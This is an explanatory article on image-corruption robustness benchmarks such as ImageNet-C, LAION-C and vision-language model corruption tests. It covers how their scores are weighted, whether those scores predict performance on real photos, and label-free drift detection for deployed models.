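The weights can decide which model looks better for a particular product. VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a lower mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6 compared with 84.7), but it gets about 61% of pixelated photos wrong, while ResNet-18 gets about 57% wrong. A company that has to enlarge small pictures uploaded by its customers would do better to compare the plain error rates on pixelation, or to average the 15 error rates, weighting each by how often it estimates that kind of damage occurs.

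Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds a second, less visible set of weights. Ten extra percentage points of error raise the corruption error by 18 points for brightness and 11 for impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors when the brightness changes. The imbalance is much larger in the relative score. AlexNet loses 13 points of accuracy when the brightness changes and 49 under impulse noise, so the same ten points raise the relative corruption error by 77 points for brightness and 20 for impulse noise. The relative score therefore weights brightness errors about four times as heavily, although nothing about brightness makes them that much more important.

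Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE would be a plain average of error rates. AlexNet has remained the standard baseline for ImageNet-C mainly because new scores could not be compared with old ones if it changed. Benchmarks for other tasks have had to replace AlexNet. For example, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, keeps the formula but uses a different reference model.

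Hendrycks and Dietterich also set the severities themselves. Level 3 of fog and level 3 of compression don't do equal damage, and neither corresponds to a measured frequency in real photos. Severity 5, the highest level, may be too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the damage often hides the object, so a wrong answer reveals little about the classifier. But studies of test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts to the images it receives in use, usually test only at severity 5. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) does this and reports plain accuracy instead of mCE. In the invented example, Model A's corruption error would be 50% at severity 1 and 74% at severity 5, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which severities it covers.

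Image preparation can also affect the results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, used to enlarge ImageNet-C's images and then crop them, although they were already the right size. According to a copy of its notes on ecosyste.ms, removing that step in 2022 changed the order of the top two models.

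## Whether corruption scores predict performance on real images

A company whose app classifies customers' photos needs to know how well the classifier will do on those photos, where blur comes from shaky hands and dirty lenses. ImageNet-C tests classifiers on images corrupted by software, so it helps this company only if classifiers that do better on those images also do better on real photos. In 2020, two research groups tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

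### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 corruptions, and others used only unmodified pictures. One of the main natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photos that other researchers collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but classifiers do worse on the new one.

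A classifier that is better in general usually does better on any test, so a higher score on new photos doesn't show that a training method made the classifier more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to 78 standard models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new photos at each level of clean accuracy. They then compared every other model with that curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

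Suppose standard classifiers with 76% clean accuracy get 64% of the new photos right, and those with 80% get 69% right. A team retrains a 76% classifier with a new method, and it now scores 80% on clean photos and 69% on new ones. Its accuracy on the new photos has risen five points, but its effective robustness is zero, because any standard classifier with 80% clean accuracy does as well. If it scored 72% on the new photos instead, its effective robustness would be 3 points.

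Effective robustness can also rise while the classifier gets worse. If retraining lowered clean accuracy to 60%, where the curve predicts 46% on the new photos, a classifier that scored 52% on them would have an effective robustness of 6 points. But it scored 64% on those photos before retraining, so its accuracy on them would have fallen by 12 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both measures. Adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for deliberate attacks, did not do so on one set of video frames. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on average than the ordinary version.

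On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy alone predicted the standard models' accuracy almost perfectly. Effective robustness to corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24. Several models did unusually well on corruptions but no better than expected on ImageNetV2. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none was a consistent predictor across the natural tests.

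Most of the accurate models above the curve were trained on far more data, and even they weren't far above it. One network trained on 300 million Google images reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another trained on the same images was slightly below the curve.

These results are strong evidence that a corruption score doesn't measure robustness in general, but weaker evidence about real blur or fog, because ImageNetV2 is a set of ordinary photos. Effective robustness also varied little. The largest value that Taori and colleagues highlight for an accurate model on these new datasets is about 2 points, and even a useful predictor can have a low correlation with a quantity that varies so little. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that particular corruptions might still predict particular natural shifts.

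### Real blur, artwork and French shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compared classifiers' errors on 1,000 real blurry photos with their errors on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C. The photos came from Flickr searches for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". Two of the training methods tested distort the training photos. AugMix combines several simple changes, such as shifts and colour changes. DeepAugment passes each photo through an image-processing network after scrambling some of that network's internal numbers.

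| Classifier | Error on computed blur | Error on real blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| With ten times more labelled data | 59% | 54.8% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| With adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58% | 54.3% |

Every change that lowered the error on computed blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised both. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a sound proxy for robustness in the real world. The table supports this for the direction of a change but not for its size. The combined method cut the error by 20 points on computed blur and by 7 on real blur, while extra data cut it by 6 and about 4. AugMix looks better than extra data on ImageNet-C, but the two are level on real photos. With 1,000 photos, each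 error rate on real blur has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the test can't rank the four classifiers with error rates between 54% and 55%. The test also covers only blur, and computed snow or frost could resemble the real thing more or less closely than computed blur does.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ResNet-50 got 63.9% of them wrong, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photos of the same 200 classes. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error to 53.2%, while ten times more labelled data reduced it only to 62.8%. Taori and colleagues also found that the combined method helped on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. It probably helps because training on distorted textures makes a network rely less on texture. Classifiers trained on photos rely heavily on surface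 texture, and an embroidered dog doesn't have the texture of fur.

The gains did not carry over to a test on shopfronts. The classifiers learned to recognise types of business from street photos taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of similar photos, 28.6% of photos from an older camera, and 56.7% of photos from France, where the buildings look different. DeepAugment, which improves the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 60.4, raised the error on French shopfronts to 59.1%. AugMix lowered it slightly, to 55.4%. In another test, on clothing photos that varied in the size of the garment, the viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden, no method did much better than its accuracy on ordinary test photos would predict.

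The two groups therefore disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Training on distorted images helped with real blur and changed textures but did little for ordinary new photos or foreign buildings.

### How closely the training resembles the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training on distorted images helps with corruptions that resemble those distortions, which would fit both sets of results. Researchers who follow ImageNet-C's rules leave its 15 corruptions out of training, but a permitted distortion can resemble one of them. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photo produces something like motion blur. In a small experiment, classifiers trained with shifts and other geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary classifier, while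 those trained with colour changes did not.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use the embeddings of a classifier that trained without special distortions. They apply a distortion to 100 images and record how the embeddings move on average, which turns the distortion into a single list of numbers. They do the same for random versions of a corruption and average the results. They then draw 100,000 random samples from a training method's distortions and find the one closest to the corruption:

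minimal sample distance = distance from the average corruption to the nearest training distortion

Suppose each list had only two numbers. A corruption moves the embeddings by (3, 4), and three training distortions move them by (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−5, 0). The minimal sample distance is 1, the distance to the second distortion, although the average of the three distortions is 4.7 away. The measure uses the nearest distortion because a few similar training examples are enough for a network to learn to handle a corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

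They tested the measure on small images with 512 training methods, one for each combination of nine simple changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-C̄ from the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error on both benchmarks.

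| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Stylised photos | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian's advantage falls from 8.8 points to 1.1. Noise makes up a fifth of the ImageNet-C score, so a method that mainly teaches a network to handle noise can look robust in general. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because five models that don't rely mainly on training distortions showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions.

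Even on the second benchmark, results depend on which corruptions it includes. If it had left out two of its ten, Patch Gaussian would have beaten ordinary training by only 0.2 points. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like data, with one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. They don't expect ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions to work as the development set, because they are too similar to the 15 in the main test.

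They did not test real photos, so their explanation of the dispute is still a hypothesis. It is consistent with the shopfront results, because shifting, blurring or recolouring a photo of a Texan pharmacy does not make it look like a French one.

### Corruptions that follow the scene

Another way to bring the test closer to reality is to make the damage more realistic. Fog in ImageNet-C ignores how far away things are, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, compute it from the distance to each point in the scene:

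foggy pixel = *t* × clear pixel + (1 − *t*) × colour of the fog, where *t* = e^(−β × distance)

The constant β sets how thick the fog is. With β = 0.05 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 61% of its original light and a car 50 metres away keeps 8%. A classifier that detects distant cyclists might do well in ImageNet-C's fog, which doesn't depend on distance, and badly in this one. The collection has 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Motion blur, for example, smears near objects more than distant ones, and a plant can hide part of a fridge when the camera moves. Ordinary photos don't record distance, so another network has to estimate it.

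Training on flat corruptions helped much less with three-dimensional ones. Kar and colleagues trained a network to estimate which way each surface in a photo faces. Adding ImageNet-C's corruptions to its training cut its error by 10% on flat corruptions and by 3% on three-dimensional ones. Among ImageNet classifiers, adding DeepAugment to AugMix also lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) much more on ImageNet-C than on the three-dimensional version.

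It is less certain that the new corruptions are better at predicting performance on real photos. Kar and colleagues had few labelled photos with real damage, so they compared their out-of-focus effect with one made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program. A network's errors on the two versions of 200 images had a correlation of 0.80, much higher than for ImageNet-C's flat blur. This comparison covered only one type of damage, and software produced both versions. Adding three-dimensional corruptions to the training as well further reduced the error on those corruptions, but did not reduce the error on a collection of ordinary internet photos.

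### Models that have already seen the damage

All of these tests assume the damage is new to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues encountered this problem with ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as drawings and toys. One network's error on it fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after training on a billion Instagram pictures, but people post drawings and toys on Instagram, so the renditions may not have been new to the network.

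The same is true of blur and compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They then designed six distortions, each with five strengths, that should be rare even on the web, and applied them to ImageNet photos sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION and the new set is about 70.

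They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted images, each shown for 2.5 seconds and followed by 2 seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. EVA is the most accurate model tested. GPT-4o is a general model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
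| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic of small photos | 58% | 51% | 49% | 43% | 28% |
| Bent vertical lines | 55% | 44% | 54% | 45% | 19% |
| Digital glitches | 79% | 71% | 71% | 65% | 21% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63% | 53% | 97% | 80% | 23% |
| Shapes or stickers over the photo (average of two) | 38% | 32% | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| All six | 55% | 47% | 68% | 54% | 20% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman". That description still fits ResNet-50 here, but EVA scores higher overall than the "best person" column, even though that column combines the top human score for each distortion. EVA's lead comes from the checkerboard and the covered photos. At the highest strength, shapes or stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. Guessing "boat" from a strip of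 water won't help a model recognise a boat on a trailer.

ImageNet-C's rankings still have some value. Across 40 models, ImageNet-C and the new benchmark ranked roughly five in six pairs of models in the same order. But ImageNet-C no longer separates the best models well, because their scores on it are close together.

Whether a model has seen a corruption in training matters less to an operator than to a researcher measuring generalisation. If customers send blurry photos, the operator benefits from a model that handles blur, however it learned to do so. LAION-C is more relevant to damage that nobody expects. Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy for unseen challenges, but its distortions are deliberately artificial, and they didn't check whether its scores predict accuracy on real damaged photos.

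### When the score becomes the target

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider version of this problem. A goal such as robustness is too vague to measure, so developers choose a metric to represent it. Specification overfitting occurs when improving a system's score on the metric makes it worse at the goal or at its main task. For example, with adversarial training, effective robustness on the video frames rose but accuracy on the same frames fell.

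Li and colleagues trained a model on the six LAION-C distortions to check that the distorted images were still recognisable. The model's accuracy on the vertical lines distortion rose from 51% to 94%, while its accuracy on clean photos fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. The higher LAION-C score doesn't show that the model can handle unexpected damage, because the model had been trained on the same distortions.

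Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers that measured a property such as fairness or robustness in addition to performance on the main task. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve that property, and 48 examined how the attempt affected other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the additional metric. The review covers highly cited papers found by keyword and doesn't measure how often overfitting happens in practice.

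The question matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act relies on technical standards to decide whether a system complies. Roth and colleagues argue that the act assumes both that every requirement has an accurate metric and that adapting a system to meet a requirement does no harm elsewhere. If a standard required an error below 50% on ImageNet-C, the network trained with Patch Gaussian would pass with 49.3%, although it was barely better than an ordinary network on the corruptions that Mintun and colleagues added.

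### What a team can claim before release

A team with a good ImageNet-C result can state how often its classifier fails on 15 kinds of synthetic corruption at given severities. It can also say that the classifier will probably handle real blur better than one with a clearly worse blur score. A 20-point lead on synthetic blur doesn't justify promising customers a 20-point improvement on real blur, since the only direct comparison found a gain of 7 points. The score also doesn't support claims about photos from a new country or photos of objects seen from unusual angles.

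The claim is weaker if the team used ImageNet-C to choose its training distortions. In that case, the team should say which distortions it trained on and also report results on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. A small drop in accuracy, like a low relative corruption error, can also mean that the model was poor from the start. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well vision models capture an object's orientation, found this with DeiT III, whose score barely fell when something hid part of the object. DeiT III also scored higher than another model, EVA-02, on template images of the objects (0.88 compared with 0.85) but lower on real ones (0.52 compared with 0.61).

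To estimate the error rate customers will see, the team needs labelled photos from those customers or from a similar source. A random sample of 400 is enough to measure an error rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points. If only a few of those photos are foggy, the corruption benchmark is the better way to compare two candidate models in fog, because it can add fog to every photo in the test set.

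## Corruption tests for models that answer questions about images

Corruption tests for vision-language models usually work like ImageNet-C. Researchers damage the image, leave the question unchanged and count how many more answers are wrong. The results are harder to interpret than a classifier's, because the model can sometimes answer from the text. Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the options are yellow, blue and purple. A model that picks yellow will probably be right whether the photo is clear, foggy or missing, so a high score on such questions wouldn't show that it can recognise objects in foggy images.

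### Measuring how much the image helps

*VLM-RobustBench*, released in March 2026, deals with this by also asking every question without the image. It defines two measures:

visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy without an image

relative corruption error = drop in accuracy under damage / visual gain

The second measure, relative corruption error, divides the accuracy lost to image damage by the visual gain. It shares its name with an ImageNet-C score but does not use AlexNet. If damage lowers accuracy by 5 points and the visual gain is 50 points, the relative corruption error is 10%, so the model has lost a tenth of the benefit of having an image. If the visual gain is only 10 points, the same drop gives 50%. A score above 100% means the model does worse with the damaged image than with no image.

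The benchmark covers 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and its main results come from nine of them. It alters images in 49 ways. It applies 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at one, for a total of 133 settings. The questions come from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

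Strong corruption lowered scores by about 4.5 points on MMBench and 1.7 on MMMU-Pro, but the average relative corruption error was higher on MMMU-Pro (13.0%) than on MMBench (9.7%). The models lost fewer points on MMMU-Pro mainly because the images had contributed less to begin with.

Dividing by a small visual gain also magnifies the effect of chance. The smallest Qwen model had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and lost 7.4 points under the worst corruption, so its relative corruption error was 104%. An error above 100% means the model did worse with the damaged image than with no image, but here the difference was 0.3 points, or about two questions.

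The benchmark uses samples of 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro to keep the number of runs manageable. Judging by how many answers changed, one model's drop under mild damage has a margin of error of about 1 point on MMBench and 1.7 on MMMU-Pro. Averaging over nine models reduces this error less than it might seem, because they all answered the same questions. Drops of a point or two are therefore uncertain.

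### Mild-looking damage that costs more

The largest drops were far outside that margin. The table shows the average drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the four model families.

| Damage | Qwen3-VL: mild | Medium | Strong | InternVL3.5: mild | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlargement (resampling) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
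| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One model lost 34 points when the images were enlarged. The loss may depend on whether the software then crops or shrinks the enlarged image, since enlarging alone removes nothing from it. The paper's list of settings gives only the enlargement factor, which goes up to six.

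Across the nine models, mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. (Another table in the paper lists a 4-point drop from darkening for the Qwen models alone, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.6-point average but still well below 8.1.) Corruption benchmarks usually set severity by how damaged an image looks, on the assumption that images that look worse are harder for models. An operator who made the same assumption might reject dark photos and accept slightly frosted ones, although the models handle the dark ones better.

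The assumption still holds fairly well within a single type of damage. In five of the six rows above, stronger damage reduces performance more than weaker damage does, or by about the same amount. The exception is frosted-glass blur, possibly because of how the benchmark sets its strength. This blur swaps neighbouring pixels and then smooths the result, and only the smoothing increases with severity. More smoothing makes the picture look worse to a person but may also hide some of the displaced pixels.

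Over all damage types, the drop failed to rise steadily with strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If strength made no difference, three drops would be out of order 83% of the time. Many of the mild drops are within a point of zero, where chance can easily reverse two of them. The paper attributes the reversals to the models because the random seeds were fixed. Fixed seeds make a run repeatable, but the results still depend on which questions were in the sample.

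The paper suggests that the large drops occur because most of these models divide an image into small patches, which are disrupted by distortions that move pixels around. It does not test this explanation. Darkening and compression leave shapes in place, but so does noise, and strong shot noise lowered the scores of the InternVL models and Google's Gemma 3 by more than 12 points.

Unlike fog and noise, some of the single-strength alterations can also change the right answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9. If a question asks what is to the left of the lamp, or what colour the car is, a model that correctly describes the altered picture will be marked wrong.

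### Broken answers and corrected answers

A 7-point drop in accuracy can mean that corruption changed 7% of the answers from right to wrong, or that it changed 12% from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases. Its benchmark, Bench-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severities to 849 questions, and the paper tests 13 open models on it.

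The questions were chosen from a pool of 4,000 by running three small models on damaged images. A question was eligible only if damage made each model vary its answers, and a further step favoured variety. This leaves out questions that every model answers the same way regardless of the image, but the results therefore don't show how often damage causes errors in ordinary use.

For each answer, they also measured the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome:

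gap = |1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong − confidence|

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a gap of 0.1. If blur makes the model choose a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7, the gap becomes 0.7, an increase of 0.6. The paper's summary score, the Robustness Alignment Score, is the negative of this change. The score also includes a penalty, which lowers it, if the gap grows while the model's probabilities become more concentrated, which indicates overconfidence, or if the gap shrinks while the probabilities become more spread out.

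| Clean image | Damaged image | Share of all answers | Average change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.02 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.68 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | −0.52 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.01 |

The second row matters most to an operator who relies on a confidence threshold. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an average increase of 0.68 means the new wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.68. Many of them would be unknown unknowns, which a threshold of 0.65 would let through.

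The corrected answers are weak evidence that damaging an image ever helps a model see it. The paper's averages imply that when damage made a model abandon a wrong answer, the new answer was right about 40% of the time. Choosing at random among three other options would be right 33% of the time, and more often on questions with fewer options. Sui and colleagues likewise treat most of these corrections as instability. Stronger damage produced more movement towards the right answer on questions the models had got wrong, but it harmed answers that had been right even more.

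They also warn that support for an answer can fall even when the answer stays the same. This happens in individual cases, but the average change in the first row of the table is only 0.02. Losses and gains may partly cancel out.

### Choosing between two damaged scores

An earlier benchmark, R-Bench (2024), tests vision-language models on real-world corruptions. It measures absolute robustness, which is accuracy on corrupted images, and relative robustness, which is that accuracy divided by accuracy on clean images. Later studies, including the one by Sui and colleagues, still use both measures.

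On Bench-C, relative robustness and accuracy on damaged images favour different models. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 55.2% when images were damaged, the largest loss of the 13 models, while Falcon2's fell from 44.1% to 40.0%, the smallest. Falcon2 therefore has the best relative robustness (0.91 compared with 0.83 for Qwen2.5-VL), but Qwen2.5-VL answers far more questions about damaged images correctly. As with ImageNet-C's relative score, the operator should usually choose the model with the higher accuracy on damaged images.

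### Scientific figures

The answer to a question about a molecule or a graph may depend on one small label. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models, three of them closed, on chemistry and mathematics questions. They applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping to the centre, each at four severities. In a second test, they removed increasing amounts of the picture from each of the four sides in turn. The table shows accuracy on school chemistry questions from ScienceQA and multiple-choice questions from MathVista. "Cut away" is the average accuracy in the second test.

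| Model | Chemistry: clean | Damaged | Cut away | Maths: clean | Damaged | Cut away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% | 71.9% | 69.4% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | 42.5% | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% | | | |
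| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% | 32.0% | 34.5% | 11.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 38.8% |

InternVL2.5-8B lost only 1 point of accuracy in chemistry under ordinary corruption but half its accuracy when parts of the image were missing, so the first result predicted the second poorly. The test with missing parts is also less clearly a test of robustness, because the question can't be answered from the remaining image if the missing part contains the molecule in question. ChemVLM-8B, which specialises in chemistry, was no more robust than the general models.

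The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to believe as a measure of vision, because the model was 10 points more accurate with part of the image missing than with the whole image. On a third set, chemistry questions from an engineering entrance exam, it answered 0% correctly with clean images and 13.6% with parts missing. Rehman and Shafique report that repeated runs also gave 0%, and they do not settle on a cause. A problem with how the model formatted its answers, or how the software read them, could produce the same pattern. Until someone rules that out, the 15-point drop on school chemistry is weak evidence that the model is fragile.

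The entrance-exam set is too hard and probably too small to measure robustness. No model answered more than 22% of the questions correctly with clean images, and five of the seven scored higher with corrupted ones. Most of the percentages are consistent with a set of 46 questions, in which case the best score with clean images would be ten correct answers.

LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy was identical, to two decimal places, with clean and damaged images on both sets in the table. A model that ignored the images would produce the same result, but LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose when parts of the images were missing, so the images probably had some effect. Asking the questions without images would help settle this. The paper's own index, RCI, combines accuracy loss with up to three other signals. By that index, LLaVA-NeXT is less robust than GPT-4.1 on the mathematics questions, although only GPT-4.1 lost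 accuracy there.

### Damage to images, sound and text together

Some models also take sound, and in real use all their inputs can be of poor quality at once. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 such models on 273 questions that come with text, sound and a video or picture. They damaged the text in four ways, the images in seven and the sound in three. Annotators removed damaged images and recordings that people could no longer interpret. The table shows the drop in percentage points at the highest severity.

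| Damage | Average of 14 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual noise | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Missing words | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Shuffled words | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Muted sound | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Missing stretch of sound | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Motion blur | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Low resolution | 0.8 | −0.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on clean inputs, at 84.2%, but noise lowered its accuracy about as much as it lowered the average model's. Its small gain at low resolution could easily be due to chance with 273 questions.

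Removing uninterpretable inputs makes the test fairer but also easier. At the highest severity, the annotators kept 64% of the damaged images and recordings overall, but only 17% of the images with hidden areas. The remaining cases are probably the easier ones, so the measured performance drops for hidden areas, brightness, and missing or muted sound are likely too small.

For four of the models, Kang and colleagues also damaged two or three inputs at once. Accuracy depended much more on whether the visual damage was severe than on how many inputs were damaged. All four models did worst with heavy visual noise and a few missing words. They did better with the same noise and many missing words, and a comparison covering all 14 models found the same reversal. One explanation they suggest is that a model relies more on the picture when the text is obviously broken, but the experiment can't confirm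 this.

### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models don't reliably lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the larger models in each family lost slightly less on MMBench, but the larger Qwen models lost more on MMMU-Pro. These trends are weak because each family had only two or three sizes. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model also had more accuracy to lose, which would explain its larger drop. Its visual gain on MMMU-Pro was 17.0 points, compared with 7.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model. It still answered about 39% of the questions with corrupted images correctly, compared with 32% for the smaller model.

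The same applies to reasoning. The benchmark compares Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to think step by step, and a separate version trained to reason at length. The figures below for damaged inputs are averages over all 133 settings.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMBench: clean | Damaged | MMMU-Pro: clean | Damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 90.2% | 87.7% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
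| Step-by-step prompt | 89.6% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 38.9% |
| Reasoning version | 91.1% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 46.2% |

Reasoning did not reduce the loss in accuracy on either set. On MMMU-Pro it increased the loss from 0.5 to 3.8 points, but the reasoning version's accuracy on the damaged questions was still 11.5 points higher than the direct version's. On MMBench, where most questions depend on seeing the picture properly, reasoning made little difference.

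These comparisons come from small open models. The closed models in the four studies, which include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were evaluated on different tests and questions, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. Sui and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on 100 Bench-C questions, where damage lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 60.4%.

### Why the studies disagree about blur

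No corruption clearly did serious harm in every study. Strong noise came closest, lowering scores by 5 to 13 points on MMBench, depending on the model family, and by about 11 points in the study by Kang and colleagues. Results varied most for blur, which did the most damage to right answers on Bench-C, but motion blur and out-of-focus blur lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points in the study with sound.

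The questions probably explain much of this difference. The selection for Bench-C favoured maps, charts and web pages, where blur can make a small label unreadable. Many of the questions in the study with sound are about people's behaviour in videos, and a viewer can follow an argument despite the blur, especially with the sound on. "Blur" also covers different effects. Frosted-glass blur, which displaces pixels, was the most harmful corruption at mild severity in *VLM-RobustBench*, but the study with sound didn't include it. The severity scales also differ, so "strong" blur in one study may be mild in another.

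A company whose model reads receipts can't rely on a good blur score from a test with videos. It could photograph a few hundred receipts twice, once in focus and once slightly out of focus. It could then ask the model the same questions three times, with the sharp photos, with the blurred photos and with no image. Comparing the first two runs would show how much accuracy drops because of blur, and comparing the first and third would show how much of the accuracy came from the receipts.

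## Evidence from systems in use

Unlike benchmark data, a deployed model's inputs come without the right answers. A hospital whose model predicts which patients will die within 14 days has to wait two weeks to check each prediction. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. In other cases, people must be paid to label the inputs, and there are too many to label them all. Kang, Guibas and colleagues calculate in *Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond* that if each of Tesla's 1.9 million cars drove for an hour a day and recorded one image a second, the fleet would produce 6.8 billion images a day, while the largest labelled image collection they cite has 300 million.

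Operators look for signs of failure that don't require labels. The methods listed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, include comparing new data with old and making estimates based on the model's uncertainty.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect a shift in images. Each method tests whether chance could explain the difference between a sample of old images and a sample of new ones. Most methods first reduce each image to a short list of numbers, because an image has too many pixels to compare efficiently.

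The best method overall used the confidence scores that the classifier already produces for each class. With ten classes, it runs ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, each measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one class's scores on the old and new images. If 30% of the old images and 55% of the new ones have a "cat" score below 0.2, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points. A Bonferroni correction accounts for running ten tests.

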